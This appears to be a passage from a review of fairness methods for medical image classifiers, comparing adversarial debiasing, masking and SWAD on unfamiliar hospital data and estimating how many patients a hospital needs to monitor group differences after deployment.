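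Other tests give less support. *MEDFAIR* tested several methods, three of them adversarial, on two pairs of datasets, one of chest X-rays and one of brain scans. No method significantly beat standard training on unfamiliar data, and some that ranked above standard training on familiar data ranked below it on unfamiliar data. With so few pairs, however, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Sutariya and Petersen removed race information by masking everything outside the lungs. This did not narrow the differences between races at a new hospital either, although masking differs from adversarial training.

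Adversarial training needs a group label for every training image. Choosing the model whose embeddings reveal least about the group also needs labels, but a hospital with a small labelled set could do it, because it only has to retrain a last layer to predict the group. Among methods that need no group labels, SWAD has the most encouraging results on unfamiliar data. It ranked first in *MEDFAIR* for overall and worst-group AUC there too, though again without a significant advantage. CAPRA's test on handheld retinal cameras reported no worst-group accuracy, so it doesn't show how well the method protects the worst-served group on unfamiliar data.

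Yang and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep measuring each group's results after they start using a classifier, whatever the developer found beforehand. If a classifier labelled about 20% of ill men as healthy, a hospital would need roughly 2,600 ill patients of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-percentage-point difference in that rate between men and women. To find that many patients from a group that makes up 5% of ill patients, the hospital would have to check the diagnoses of about 52,000 ill patients and record each one's group.
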